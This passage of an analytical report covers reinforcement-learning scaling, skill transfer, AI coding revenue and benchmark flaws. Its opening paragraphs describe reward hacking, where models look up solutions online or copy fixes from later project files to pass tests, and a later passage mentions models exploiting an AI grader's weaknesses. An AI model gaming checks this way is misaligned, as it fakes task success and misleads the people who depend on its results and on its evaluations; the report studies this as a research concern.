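These gaps allow reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as its designers intended. Barber and Denain's interviewees gave examples from coding: a model may look up the solution online, or find the repair in a later version of the project left in the files. A trick like this gets the same group score as an honest repair. If a model makes 64 attempts at a very hard task and only one passes, that attempt scores about +7.9 even if it passed by cheating. Hard tasks are especially vulnerable because they produce few honest successes to compete with the trick.

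A high pass rate can also hide reward hacking, because a model that has found a reliable trick appears to have mastered the task. A filter for easy tasks will then remove the task, but only after the model has learned the trick. Interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said that achieving it takes many rounds of revision. Barber and Denain note that models had become better at avoiding reward hacking over the previous year but that it remained a top concern.

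### Returns to more RL compute

Khatri and colleagues, at Meta and several universities, made the first large systematic study of how performance rises with RL compute. They used more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia chips, mostly to train a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems, and tested it on 1,000 problems that they had held back. They found that the pass rate $R_C$ follows an S-shaped curve as RL compute $C$ grows:

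$$R_C = R_0 + (A - R_0) \times \frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start and $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. With $B$ equal to 2, close to the value for their best recipe, the model has made 10% of the gain at a third of $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 90% at three times $C_{\text{mid}}$. That ninefold increase in compute produces 80% of the total gain, and the next ninefold increase adds less than 10%.

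When they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of their largest run, it closely predicted the results up to 100,000 hours. The estimated ceiling varied between recipes. Using more precise arithmetic in one part of the model raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Some recipes that looked better with little compute did worse with a lot, so a developer who ran only small experiments could choose the wrong one.

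Each curve applies to one model and one set of training problems. Allowing longer answers raised the ceiling, and so did using a larger model, which surpassed the smaller model's final result with a sixth of the RL compute. A flattening curve therefore shows that a particular combination is nearing its limit, and a developer can raise the ceiling by spending money elsewhere, such as on a larger model.

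In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord is more pessimistic about leading models. He compared two charts that OpenAI had published for o1. In one, letting the model use 100 times more compute to answer raised its score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%. In the other, 100 times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times more RL compute. OpenAI's chart for o3, o1's successor, showed a similar slope.

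Ord argues that RL was still good value at first despite such poor returns, because it started as a tiny part of the total training cost. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* likewise says that o1 outperformed its likely predecessor without using much more training compute. The table below shows Ord's arithmetic for a model whose pretraining costs 100 units.

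| RL compute | Total training compute | Effect of the last tenfold rise in RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | Total up 9% |
| 100 | 200 | Total up 82% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | Total 5.5 times as large |

A July 2025 chart from xAI suggested that its model Grok 4 had already reached the third row. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind, and he expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase.

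Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* had made a related argument earlier, that RL compute could not keep growing so fast for long. OpenAI used ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and released it four months later. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would soon match the compute of the largest training runs. After that it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. It is hard to say when any developer reached that point, because estimates of RL's share of compute are uncertain even for published models. Epoch AI put the RL compute for DeepSeek's R1 at about 20% of its pretraining compute, while Khatri and colleagues give 3.75% for R1-Zero, a closely related model.

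In February 2026, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* responded to Ord, objecting that his 10,000-fold estimate comes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis. It adds that better methods can steepen the curve. In tests by Khatri and colleagues, their own recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though the tests used far less compute than OpenAI did. Since o1 and o3, developers have also put much of their effort into new subjects instead of pushing mathematics and code as far as possible.

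The reply weakens Ord's estimate of the slope, but his table doesn't depend on the slope. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL is expensive however much it improves the model. METR's November 2026 update shows that models kept improving at checkable tasks after Ord wrote, but this doesn't settle the dispute either, because developers also improved their methods and pretraining over that period.

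Ord is also concerned that RL helps largely by teaching models to use longer reasoning, which customers must pay for with every question. Epoch AI agrees but expects the cost of any given result to fall quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost.

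Some developers have kept scaling up reinforcement learning (RL) past the stage where it was cheap. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a code editor, increased RL twentyfold on the same pretrained model and used more computing power after pretraining than during it. Kourabi and Patel wrote in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026) that the leading developers were concentrating on RL compute and getting major gains from it. These companies evidently still thought the returns were worth the money, though neither report shows the return per dollar.

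Other work from 2026 suggests that RL and pretraining depend on each other. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess because they could train many small models from scratch and check every move. They pretrained the models on human games and then used RL on puzzles. The models that predicted human moves better after pretraining also did better after RL. As the total budget grew, the best share for RL rose, from 5% to 32% for one of the smallest models. In a limited test with a language model on mathematics, longer pretraining also led to faster gains from RL. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, reports the same kind of link for Cursor's next coding model. A developer's general pretraining budget therefore affects how much its RL on code can achieve.

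Shen and colleagues also looked at whether RL teaches new skills or makes existing ones more reliable. RL greatly improved the chance of solving a puzzle on the first try, but for the larger models it barely changed the chance of solving it at least once in 16 tries. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened moves the model already favoured. On some hard ones, it brought out correct moves the model had almost never made, though it also reinforced wrong moves. Greater reliability helps programmers who want working code on the first attempt, but the gains are limited if the underlying skill comes from pretraining.

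The smooth curves may also be limited to some subjects. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents at Google DeepMind to play two video games. They could predict results at up to 100 times more compute, but only after replacing the average game score with a rating based on how often one agent beat another. In one game the best model size didn't rise steadily with compute, and they argue that scaling is not predictable in every possible environment. Their agents were not language models, but the result is still a reason not to assume that the curves for mathematics will hold for office work or scientific research, where rewards may be just as irregular.

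### Does the skill carry over to other subjects?

If training on mathematics and code also improved a model's work in law, medicine or management, spending on those two subjects would be strong evidence about the future of AI in general. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) tested more than 20 open models trained for reasoning. Most of the models that did well at mathematics did not transfer those gains to other subjects. Gains transferred more in models trained with RL than in those trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked solutions.

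The 20 models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues also trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on the same mathematics questions. The RL version received a reward for a correct final answer. The imitation version copied solutions written by a larger model. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Before training | Imitation | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
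| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Both versions improved greatly at mathematics. The imitation version became worse at the other three kinds of task, while the RL version became better at programming without training on any programming tasks and kept its ability to follow instructions. Huan and colleagues found that RL changed the model's internal workings and choice of words less than imitation did, which may be why the RL version lost less of its earlier ability.

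Some of this transfer may have occurred because RL on mathematics taught the model to finish with a clear answer, which would help on almost any test. The starting model had not yet been trained to answer questions, and its score of 10% in conversation suggests that it often failed to answer in a usable form. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* provides a cleaner comparison because it separates the stages of training. Its model scored 55% on MATH-500 after learning the format by imitation, and RL on a different kind of mathematics task raised that to 65%. That is a real gain on problems the model had not trained on, but still within mathematics.

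Later tests show that transfer also depends on the direction. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), small models trained on ordinary chat requests, with a reward model as the judge, improved almost as much at mathematics and code as models trained on mathematics with an automatic checker. The reverse did not hold, because models needed a reward model to improve at open-ended writing. With an automatic checker, their writing gains levelled off whatever requests they trained on. The first result suggests that RL partly brings out abilities that a model already has, which many kinds of practice can do. But the experiments covered only single answers without long reasoning, so they are weak evidence about the coding agents that developers now sell.

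*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) compares RL on one subject at a time and finds that training on some subjects helps with the rest much more than training on others. It proposes choosing the next training subject partly by whether it would change the model's weights in the same direction as other subjects would. The need for such a method suggests that training on mathematics or code does not improve everything.

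Developers' purchases also suggest that skills learned from code and mathematics transfer only partly to other work. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks transfer less well to other abilities, and another interviewee thought demand for them might be shrinking. Demand for coding tasks remains strong, and the tasks increasingly resemble a programmer's job, with project-tracking software and code reviews as well as tests. Much of the growth is in office work, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and building spreadsheets. Many of these interviewees sell environments and have a reason to talk up new markets, but their customers would have little need for office tasks if training on code taught the same skills.

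Automatic checking also works for office tasks, though better for some than for others. A grader can compare a finished spreadsheet with a correct one, much as it compares a mathematical answer. A slide presentation has no single correct version, so the grader may be a language model working from a list of criteria, and a model in training can learn to exploit the grader's weaknesses. One researcher at an AI developer also complained that many suppliers of training environments use AI to throw together faulty copies of websites, and that many of these are useless for training.

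## What does coding earn, and what is mathematics expected to earn?

Businesses spend about $34.0 billion a year on AI coding tools, 7.7 times as much as a year earlier, according to the November 2026 *State of Enterprise AI* report by Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) gives Menlo's breakdown. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex together receive $24.0 billion, or about 70%, up from roughly $1 billion. Independent companies, including Cursor, Cognition and the app builder Lovable, receive $10.1 billion, after growing 2.9-fold.

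Those two groups account for the whole market, with no separate share for GitHub Copilot. Yet about 70% of the large companies in another survey used Copilot, more than used any other coding tool. Menlo must either count Copilot among the independents, although Microsoft owns it, or put it in another category.

The growth figure depends on what Menlo counted as coding the year before. A 7.7-fold rise to $34.0 billion implies about $4.4 billion in 2025. In a press release, Menlo Ventures (2025) gave $7.3 billion for "coding and developer tools", which would make the rise only 4.7-fold. But SaaStr's *So why are we talking so much about Cursor, Claude Code, etc?* cites $4.0 billion from Menlo's full report and describes it as 55% of AI spending by company departments. Since $4.0 billion is 55% of $7.3 billion, Menlo seems to have labelled the whole departmental total as coding in the press release,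 so the higher growth rate is probably right.

Surveys by two investors disagree about which AI developer leads, and each puts the developer that the investor has backed ahead. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, ran the survey that found so many Copilot users, for which it questioned 100 chief information officers. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports that OpenAI had about 56% of these companies' spending on models, and that they expected Anthropic's share to be about 18% in 2026. Menlo, an investor in Anthropic, gives Anthropic 55% and OpenAI 31% of what businesses pay for direct access to models. Andreessen Horowitz surveyed only large companies, and did so when GPT-5.2 was OpenAI's latest model, so the market may have changed before Menlo's survey.

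### How much of AI revenue comes from code?

Coding's share of business spending on AI could be from a fifth to almost three quarters, depending on the measure. Menlo's $34.0 billion for coding is 44% of the $77.3 billion it estimates businesses spend on AI applications. *Компании увеличили расходы на внедрение ИИ в 5,4 раза* (2026), a Russian summary of Menlo's report, puts all their spending on putting AI to use at $176.8 billion a year, and coding's $34.0 billion is 19% of that. The larger total includes payments for direct access to models, and programmers also use some of that access to write software.

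Ramp, which supplies businesses with payment cards and expense software, sees what its customers pay. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October 2026 AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Ramp classifies this spending by department rather than by use, so it may count the cost of a customer service chatbot as engineering if engineers build it. Its customers are also not typical of all businesses, so 72% is probably too high for the whole economy.

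Ramp's data also show that the top 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers. Many of these businesses are technology or finance companies backed by venture capital. The median firm spends $16.32 per employee per month. If investors stopped funding the heavy users, sales of coding tools could fall even if the tools worked well.

Spending growth had slowed by the autumn. Engineering teams spent less in October than at their summer peak, although they used the models more. Overall AI spending rose 1.65% from September while the average price per token fell 21%, implying that customers bought almost 30% more tokens. Customer-service departments accounted for much of the growth, as their share of assigned spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3%. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility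 that demand for Claude Code is nearing saturation. Ramp's figures are consistent with that, but also with use still growing fast while falling prices hold down spending.

### Why the revenue figures differ

Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, more than in the entire first half. Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) points out that the quarterly growth rate fell from 144% to 47%. Auditors have to check the annual accounts in a US prospectus, but Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) notes that the nine-month accounts are unaudited.

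Run rates make fast growth look even larger. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) puts Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2025 at $9 billion, which was about twice its revenue for that year. By late May 2026 the run rate was $47 billion. This closely matched revenue for the second quarter, which was $11.56 billion, or about $46 billion a year.

OpenAI's figures are harder to check because they come from executives and unnamed sources. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) cites a person familiar with the company's presentation to investors. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that annualised revenue (the run rate) had grown 70% during the quarter. Exame's *Após semestre difícil, OpenAI vê receita anualizada crescer 70%, diz Brockman* (2026) reports that he credited much of the growth to programming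 and office tools, after a difficult first half of the year in which Codex had attracted little attention.

The 50% and 70% growth figures are compatible, because a run rate reflects only the latest pace. Press reports had put OpenAI's recurring revenue at about $70 billion a year, but *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports a revised figure of $50 billion, partly because of different accounting. The revised figure fits the reported growth and quarterly revenue much better. If the run rate grew smoothly by 70% to reach $50 billion in September, OpenAI would have earned about $10.6 billion over the quarter, close to the reported $10 billion. If it had reached $70 billion instead, OpenAI would have earned almost $15 billion. *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the run rate had not risen by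 the end of November and that the company's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its internal projections.

The two companies also count some sales differently. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model, and the cloud company keeps $20. A developer that reports gross revenue records $100 in sales and a $20 expense, while one that reports net revenue records $80 in sales. Both keep $80. Futurum Group says Anthropic's gross reporting makes its headline revenue look larger than that of companies that report net, so its lead over OpenAI, $17 billion to $10 billion, is probably overstated.

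Menlo's estimates combine a survey of nearly 400 US executives with public accounts and other data. They match the companies' accounts only if they describe the current annual pace of spending, not the total over the past year. Menlo estimates that businesses spend $122.7 billion a year with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. thezvi puts Anthropic's revenue for the 12 months to September at $35 billion. OpenAI's was probably no more than about $30 billion, assuming that its revenue in each of the two quarters before April was no higher than in the April–June quarter. If Menlo's figure were a total for the year, Google would have needed about $58 billion, which is implausible for the smallest of the three in Menlo's own data. Multiplying Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by four and adding OpenAI's run rate gives almost $118 billion, much closer to Menlo's total. If Menlo calculated the $34.0 billion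 for coding in the same way, businesses were spending at that pace in September and had spent much less over the previous year.

Adding up companies' sales can also count the same dollar twice. If a programmer pays Cursor and Cursor pays Anthropic part of that money to use Claude, both companies record revenue. Estimates of "the AI market" diverge even more when some include chips, services and other software. The 2025 figures in Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* range from Menlo's $37 billion for US businesses' spending on generative AI to the research firm Gartner's forecast of $1.478 trillion for all AI spending worldwide.

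### Does the revenue cover the costs?

Anthropic earns far more from customers than it spends on serving them. The table lists the $16.29 billion it earned in the first half of 2026, followed by the costs that Tom's Hardware takes or estimates from the company's accounts. The last two rows combine those estimates with the reported operating loss.

| First half of 2026 | Cost | Left over |
|---|---|---|
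| Revenue | | $16.29 billion |
| Serving customers | $2.38 billion | $13.91 billion |
| Partner fees and marketing | About $3.2 billion | About $10.8 billion |
| Computing for research and internal use | At least $5.93 billion | At most about $4.8 billion |
| Everything else, including staff | About $5.5 billion | Loss of $0.69 billion |

Revenue was therefore almost seven times serving costs. It would also have covered partner fees, marketing and research computing, but not staff and other costs on top of those. Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar after serving costs in 2026, up from 12 cents a year earlier.

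The improvement may not last, because it came when Anthropic could not get enough computing power to meet demand. Anthropic therefore had little idle capacity to pay for and could sell what it had at good prices. The serving margin, unlike the operating loss, also depends on how Anthropic splits the cost of its shared chips between research and service.

Revenue per dollar of total computing cost avoids this accounting problem because it includes both uses. Tom's Hardware reports that it rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

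| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | About $1.40 | $2.08 | About $1.70 |

The ratio fell in the third quarter because computing costs, driven up partly by expensive short-term purchases, grew faster than revenue. Anthropic would have made an operating profit without a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Price reductions and discounts reduced revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Nolan reports that the operating margin, excluding share-based pay and the donation charge, fell from 19% to 15%.

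Anthropic's future computing contracts will be harder to cover from revenue. Roughly $70 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. To earn $1.70 of revenue per dollar of computing, it would need about $119 billion, or 75% more than that pace. Anthropic can survive a shortfall for a while. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts its cash and short-term investments at $131.8 billion at the end of September. It then raised more from its share sale, but most of this money came from investors, not coding customers.

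OpenAI's revenue covers much less of its costs. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, which implies costs of nearly $21 billion. Revenue covered about 48% of those costs, up from roughly 40% in the second quarter. OpenAI also serves far more people who pay nothing, and only 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay, so its losses are poor evidence that selling coding tools is unprofitable.

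### Do buyers get their money's worth?

At the end of September, more than 11,900 Anthropic customers had spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from just over 950 a year earlier, Financial Express reports. Net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending around nine times as much as a year before. Customers who increase their spending that much probably find the products useful, though they may not yet know how much the products are worth to them.

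The heaviest users, the top 1% of firms in Ramp's data, spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI. If an employee costs $20,000 a month, an invented but plausible figure for a well-paid engineer, AI has to add about 51% to the value of that person's work to pay for itself. Some of these firms resell AI inside their own products, so they can recover the money from customers instead. The median firm would break even if AI saved each employee a few minutes a month.

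METR ran a randomised trial of whether AI coding tools save time, published in 2025 as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced programmers brought 246 tasks from large software projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

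The trial shows that programmers' own estimates can be wrong even about the direction of the effect. It is weak evidence about tools sold in late 2026, because the models have improved so much since then and the participants knew their projects unusually well. METR tried again with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. The returning programmers took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, but both results were consistent with no effect. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Those tasks were probably the ones where AI helped most, so METR thought the true gain was likely to be larger.

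Programmers can finish tasks faster without their company releasing much more software. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Part of the gap could arise because writing code is only part of the work on a release. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and fix what goes wrong. If writing code takes 36% of the work, doing it 2.8 times as fast cuts the total by about 23%, which lets the same team release 30% more. The lack of a matching rise in downloads is more worrying for companies buying AI tools, because they earn nothing from extra releases that nobody wants.

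Anthropic, which uses its own coding tool heavily, has a similar gap between code and results. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports the company's claim that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company's prospectus doesn't define a contribution, and no outsider has verified the figure. Revenue per employee rose less than fivefold in the year to September, from $1.4 million to over $6.6 million, and much of the increase came from rising demand for Claude. The code Claude writes may have helped Anthropic earn more, but the amount of code doesn't show how much it helped.

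Surveys of managers suggest that most companies are still waiting for a large return. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 40% of respondents at large organisations were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Organisations are still trying to capture more of the benefits that individual workers get from AI, according to the report. In a Gartner survey described by Big Technology, only 13% of chief information officers thought their organisations had gained significant or transformational value from AI. These surveys cover every use of AI, and coding may well do better than the average. They also rely on managers' impressions, and METR's trial gives reason to think these could be too high or too low.

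The evidence on buyers' returns is therefore weaker than the evidence on sales. Programmers probably save time with current tools, but nobody has shown that most buyers gain more than they pay. That matters for AI developers' finances, since a customer can increase its budget ninefold once as an experiment but will need measurable returns to do it again.

### The market for mathematics

Mathematics earns very little on its own. Menlo estimates that all AI applications other than coding and chatbots account for about $18 billion, which includes any tools for mathematicians along with healthcare, law, marketing and everything else. If, hypothetically, 100,000 research mathematicians each paid $200 a month, a developer would earn $240 million a year, less than 1% of what businesses spend on coding tools. Backers of mathematics models therefore expect most of the money to come from other fields.

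Verified software is the most direct extension of formal proof. Programmers write down exactly what a program must do, then use a prover to try to show that the code does it in every case. Few companies do this because it takes so much skilled work. When researchers verified seL4, a small operating system core, in 2009, they spent about 20 person-years on the proof and its tools for roughly 8,700 lines of code. At an assumed $250,000 per person-year, that comes to about $575 a line. A model that did nine tenths of the work would bring the labor cost below $60 a line, which might make verification worthwhile for aircraft controls, medical devices or software that protects a bank's money.

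Coding models could increase demand for such proofs. When they write code faster than people can review it, a company might pay for proofs to avoid a bottleneck like the one Demirer, Musolff and Yang suggest. But someone still has to state correctly what the software should do. Most companies have never written such a statement for their products, and they would have to update it whenever their plans changed. Proof is likely to spread first in small, stable programs where failure is expensive, a much narrower market than programming as a whole.

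Chip designers already pay for mathematical checks, known as formal verification, because they can't easily repair a chip after manufacturing it. In 1994 a fault in how Intel's Pentium processor divided numbers led the company to take a $475 million charge. Chipmakers have large budgets and have used formal verification for decades, but strong incumbents such as Synopsys and Cadence sell software for it. To compete, a mathematics model would have to find faults those programs miss or reduce the expert work needed to run them.

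Quantitative trading firms hire mathematicians to price contracts, measure risk and look for patterns in markets. A model that could do some of that work might be worth a great deal to each firm, but there are few such firms. Formal proof helps less here than in software. It can show that a pricing formula follows from certain assumptions, but those assumptions often fail in real markets, and no proof checker can detect that in advance.

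Scientific research offers the largest potential benefits and the least certain income. Better mathematics could help scientists build models of materials or living cells, but they would still need experiments to test those models. An AI developer would also have trouble charging for the results, because nobody can patent a theorem and anyone can use a published proof. The developer could sell access to its AI model or negotiate a share of the profits from a drug or material, but either way the income would depend on years of work by other people.

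General developers can wait longer for these markets than a start-up can, because they already sell the same models for coding and office work. Big Technology suggests accounting, finance and business intelligence as commercial uses for models that solve difficult mathematical problems. Much of that work requires careful arithmetic and sound data handling rather than proofs of new theorems. Skill at advanced mathematics may still make a model more reliable at ordinary reasoning. But customers pay one price for the whole model, so even detailed financial accounts would not show how much revenue came from mathematics.

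## How much capability has the spending bought so far?

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI previewed o1. Its earlier estimate, in *Machine Learning Trends*, was 15.5 points a year since the start of 2024, with a 90% confidence interval of 13 to 18. On this scale, GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out less than 14 months earlier.

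The newest record is above the trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, five points more than the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A line rising 14 points a year from GPT-5's 150 would have reached about 168 by then. They caution that this is a single data point. Scores also shift as Epoch adds results and changes its methods. Lee's earlier *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put Astra at 166 instead of 169. Three points is about a fifth of a year's progress, so the index is a better guide to trends over two years than over a few months.

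The table gives each developer's best score among models released by 2 August 2026, with Epoch's 90% range.

| Developer | Model | ECI | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 154.6–158.3 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 152.5–157.1 |
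| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 154.4 | 152.2–156.1 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 | 152.1–156.6 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 153.9 | 152.4–155.9 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 150.2–154.0 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 | 147.8 | 143.4–150.5 |

Capital expenditure is a poor guide to these scores. Meta plans to spend well over $100 billion in 2026, yet its best model was no better than those of three Chinese developers. The ranking also changes quickly. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166, level with Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

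### Why time horizons became hard to measure

METR's 50% time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is roughly a 200-fold increase in under three years, or one doubling every four and a half months. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, tested in the spring of 2026, METR reported only that the horizon was at least 16 hours.

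The difficulty was a shortage of long tasks. METR's January 2026 update raised the number estimated to take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. When a model passes nearly all the shorter tasks, its horizon depends heavily on how it does on those 31. Suppose that they average 12 hours, that the model passes 19 of them, and that the slope $\beta$ in METR's formula is 0.8 (an invented but reasonable value). Using only those tasks, the horizon would be:

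$$h = 12 \times \left(\frac{19}{12}\right)^{1/0.8} \approx 21 \text{ hours}$$

If the model passes two more tasks, the fraction becomes 21/10 and the horizon jumps to about 30 hours. METR's actual fit uses every task, but most of the extra ones are too short to make the estimate more precise. The estimate also depends on the task set. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, then revised it to 3 hours 34 minutes in the January update.

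METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which Metavert considers more useful for deciding how much work to give a model without review. With the same slope of 0.8, the 80% horizon would be less than a fifth of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 21 hours would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of under four hours. By November, Kinniment and colleagues were describing capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

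### From 5% to saturation in mathematics

Epoch AI released Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of problems with checkable answers, in July 2025. The best model at the time solved about 5% of the 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

The two figures come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected set, with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections can explain only a little of the rise. Even if no model could have scored on 42% of the original Tier 4 problems, the best model of July 2025 would have solved only about 9% of the rest.

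Scores on the corrected set are easier to compare. Vellum, which makes tools for building AI products, lists 73.2% for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, and 87.8% for Fable 5.1. OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has had access to many of the problems, which is a reason for caution about its own model's score. Fable 5.1 comes from a rival company, so its score suggests that most of the gain is real.

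Epoch then declared Tier 4 saturated, and models have moved on to problems that nobody had solved. thezvi writes in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If this second-hand account is right, mathematicians would mainly need to check that the formal statement in Lean matches the Riemann Hypothesis. Such a proof is more impressive than any benchmark score but harder to place on a trend line.

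Saturation affects the ECI as well. Its S-shaped curve approaches 100% but never reaches it, so a perfect score would imply unlimited ability. Anyone fitting the curve therefore has to replace 100% with a slightly lower score. On the standard version of the curve, 99.9% implies a gap between ability and difficulty 50% larger than 99% does. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the index. The problem grows as leading models get perfect scores more often.

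### What went wrong with SWE-bench

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having programmers screen its 500 bug-fixing problems. In February 2026 the company said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Its researchers had audited 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. A test might, for example, require a function name that the instructions never mention.

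The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A model that has memorized the original fix can pass a faulty test that would reject an equally good new fix. At least 16% of the problems in the full set are faulty. If their tests rejected every independent solution, an excellent programmer who had never seen the projects could score no more than about 84%, and a higher score would suggest memorization more than skill.

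Scale AI designed SWE-bench Pro to be harder to memorise, using projects whose licences discourage developers from training on them, along with private code from start-ups. OpenAI has since withdrawn its support for that benchmark too. LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* gives Fable 5 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro 58.6%, a gap of almost 22 points, although the two models were only two points apart on the ECI.

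Such problems are common. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026 and judged one sound and three flawed. Epoch had too little information to judge the other four.

Models are still improving on newer coding tests. Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, up from 56.3% for Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released ten weeks earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. But a company's newer model does not improve on its predecessor in every test.

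### Subjects that are harder to check

The table compares OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, with GPT-6 Astra, released in September. The first three results come from Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, and the last two from OpenAI.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench v4.0 (work typed at a command line) | 37% | 56% |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA (questions about existing code) | 54% | 62% |
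| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72% | 68% |
| Database migration, OpenAI's internal test | 42.7% | 63.9% |
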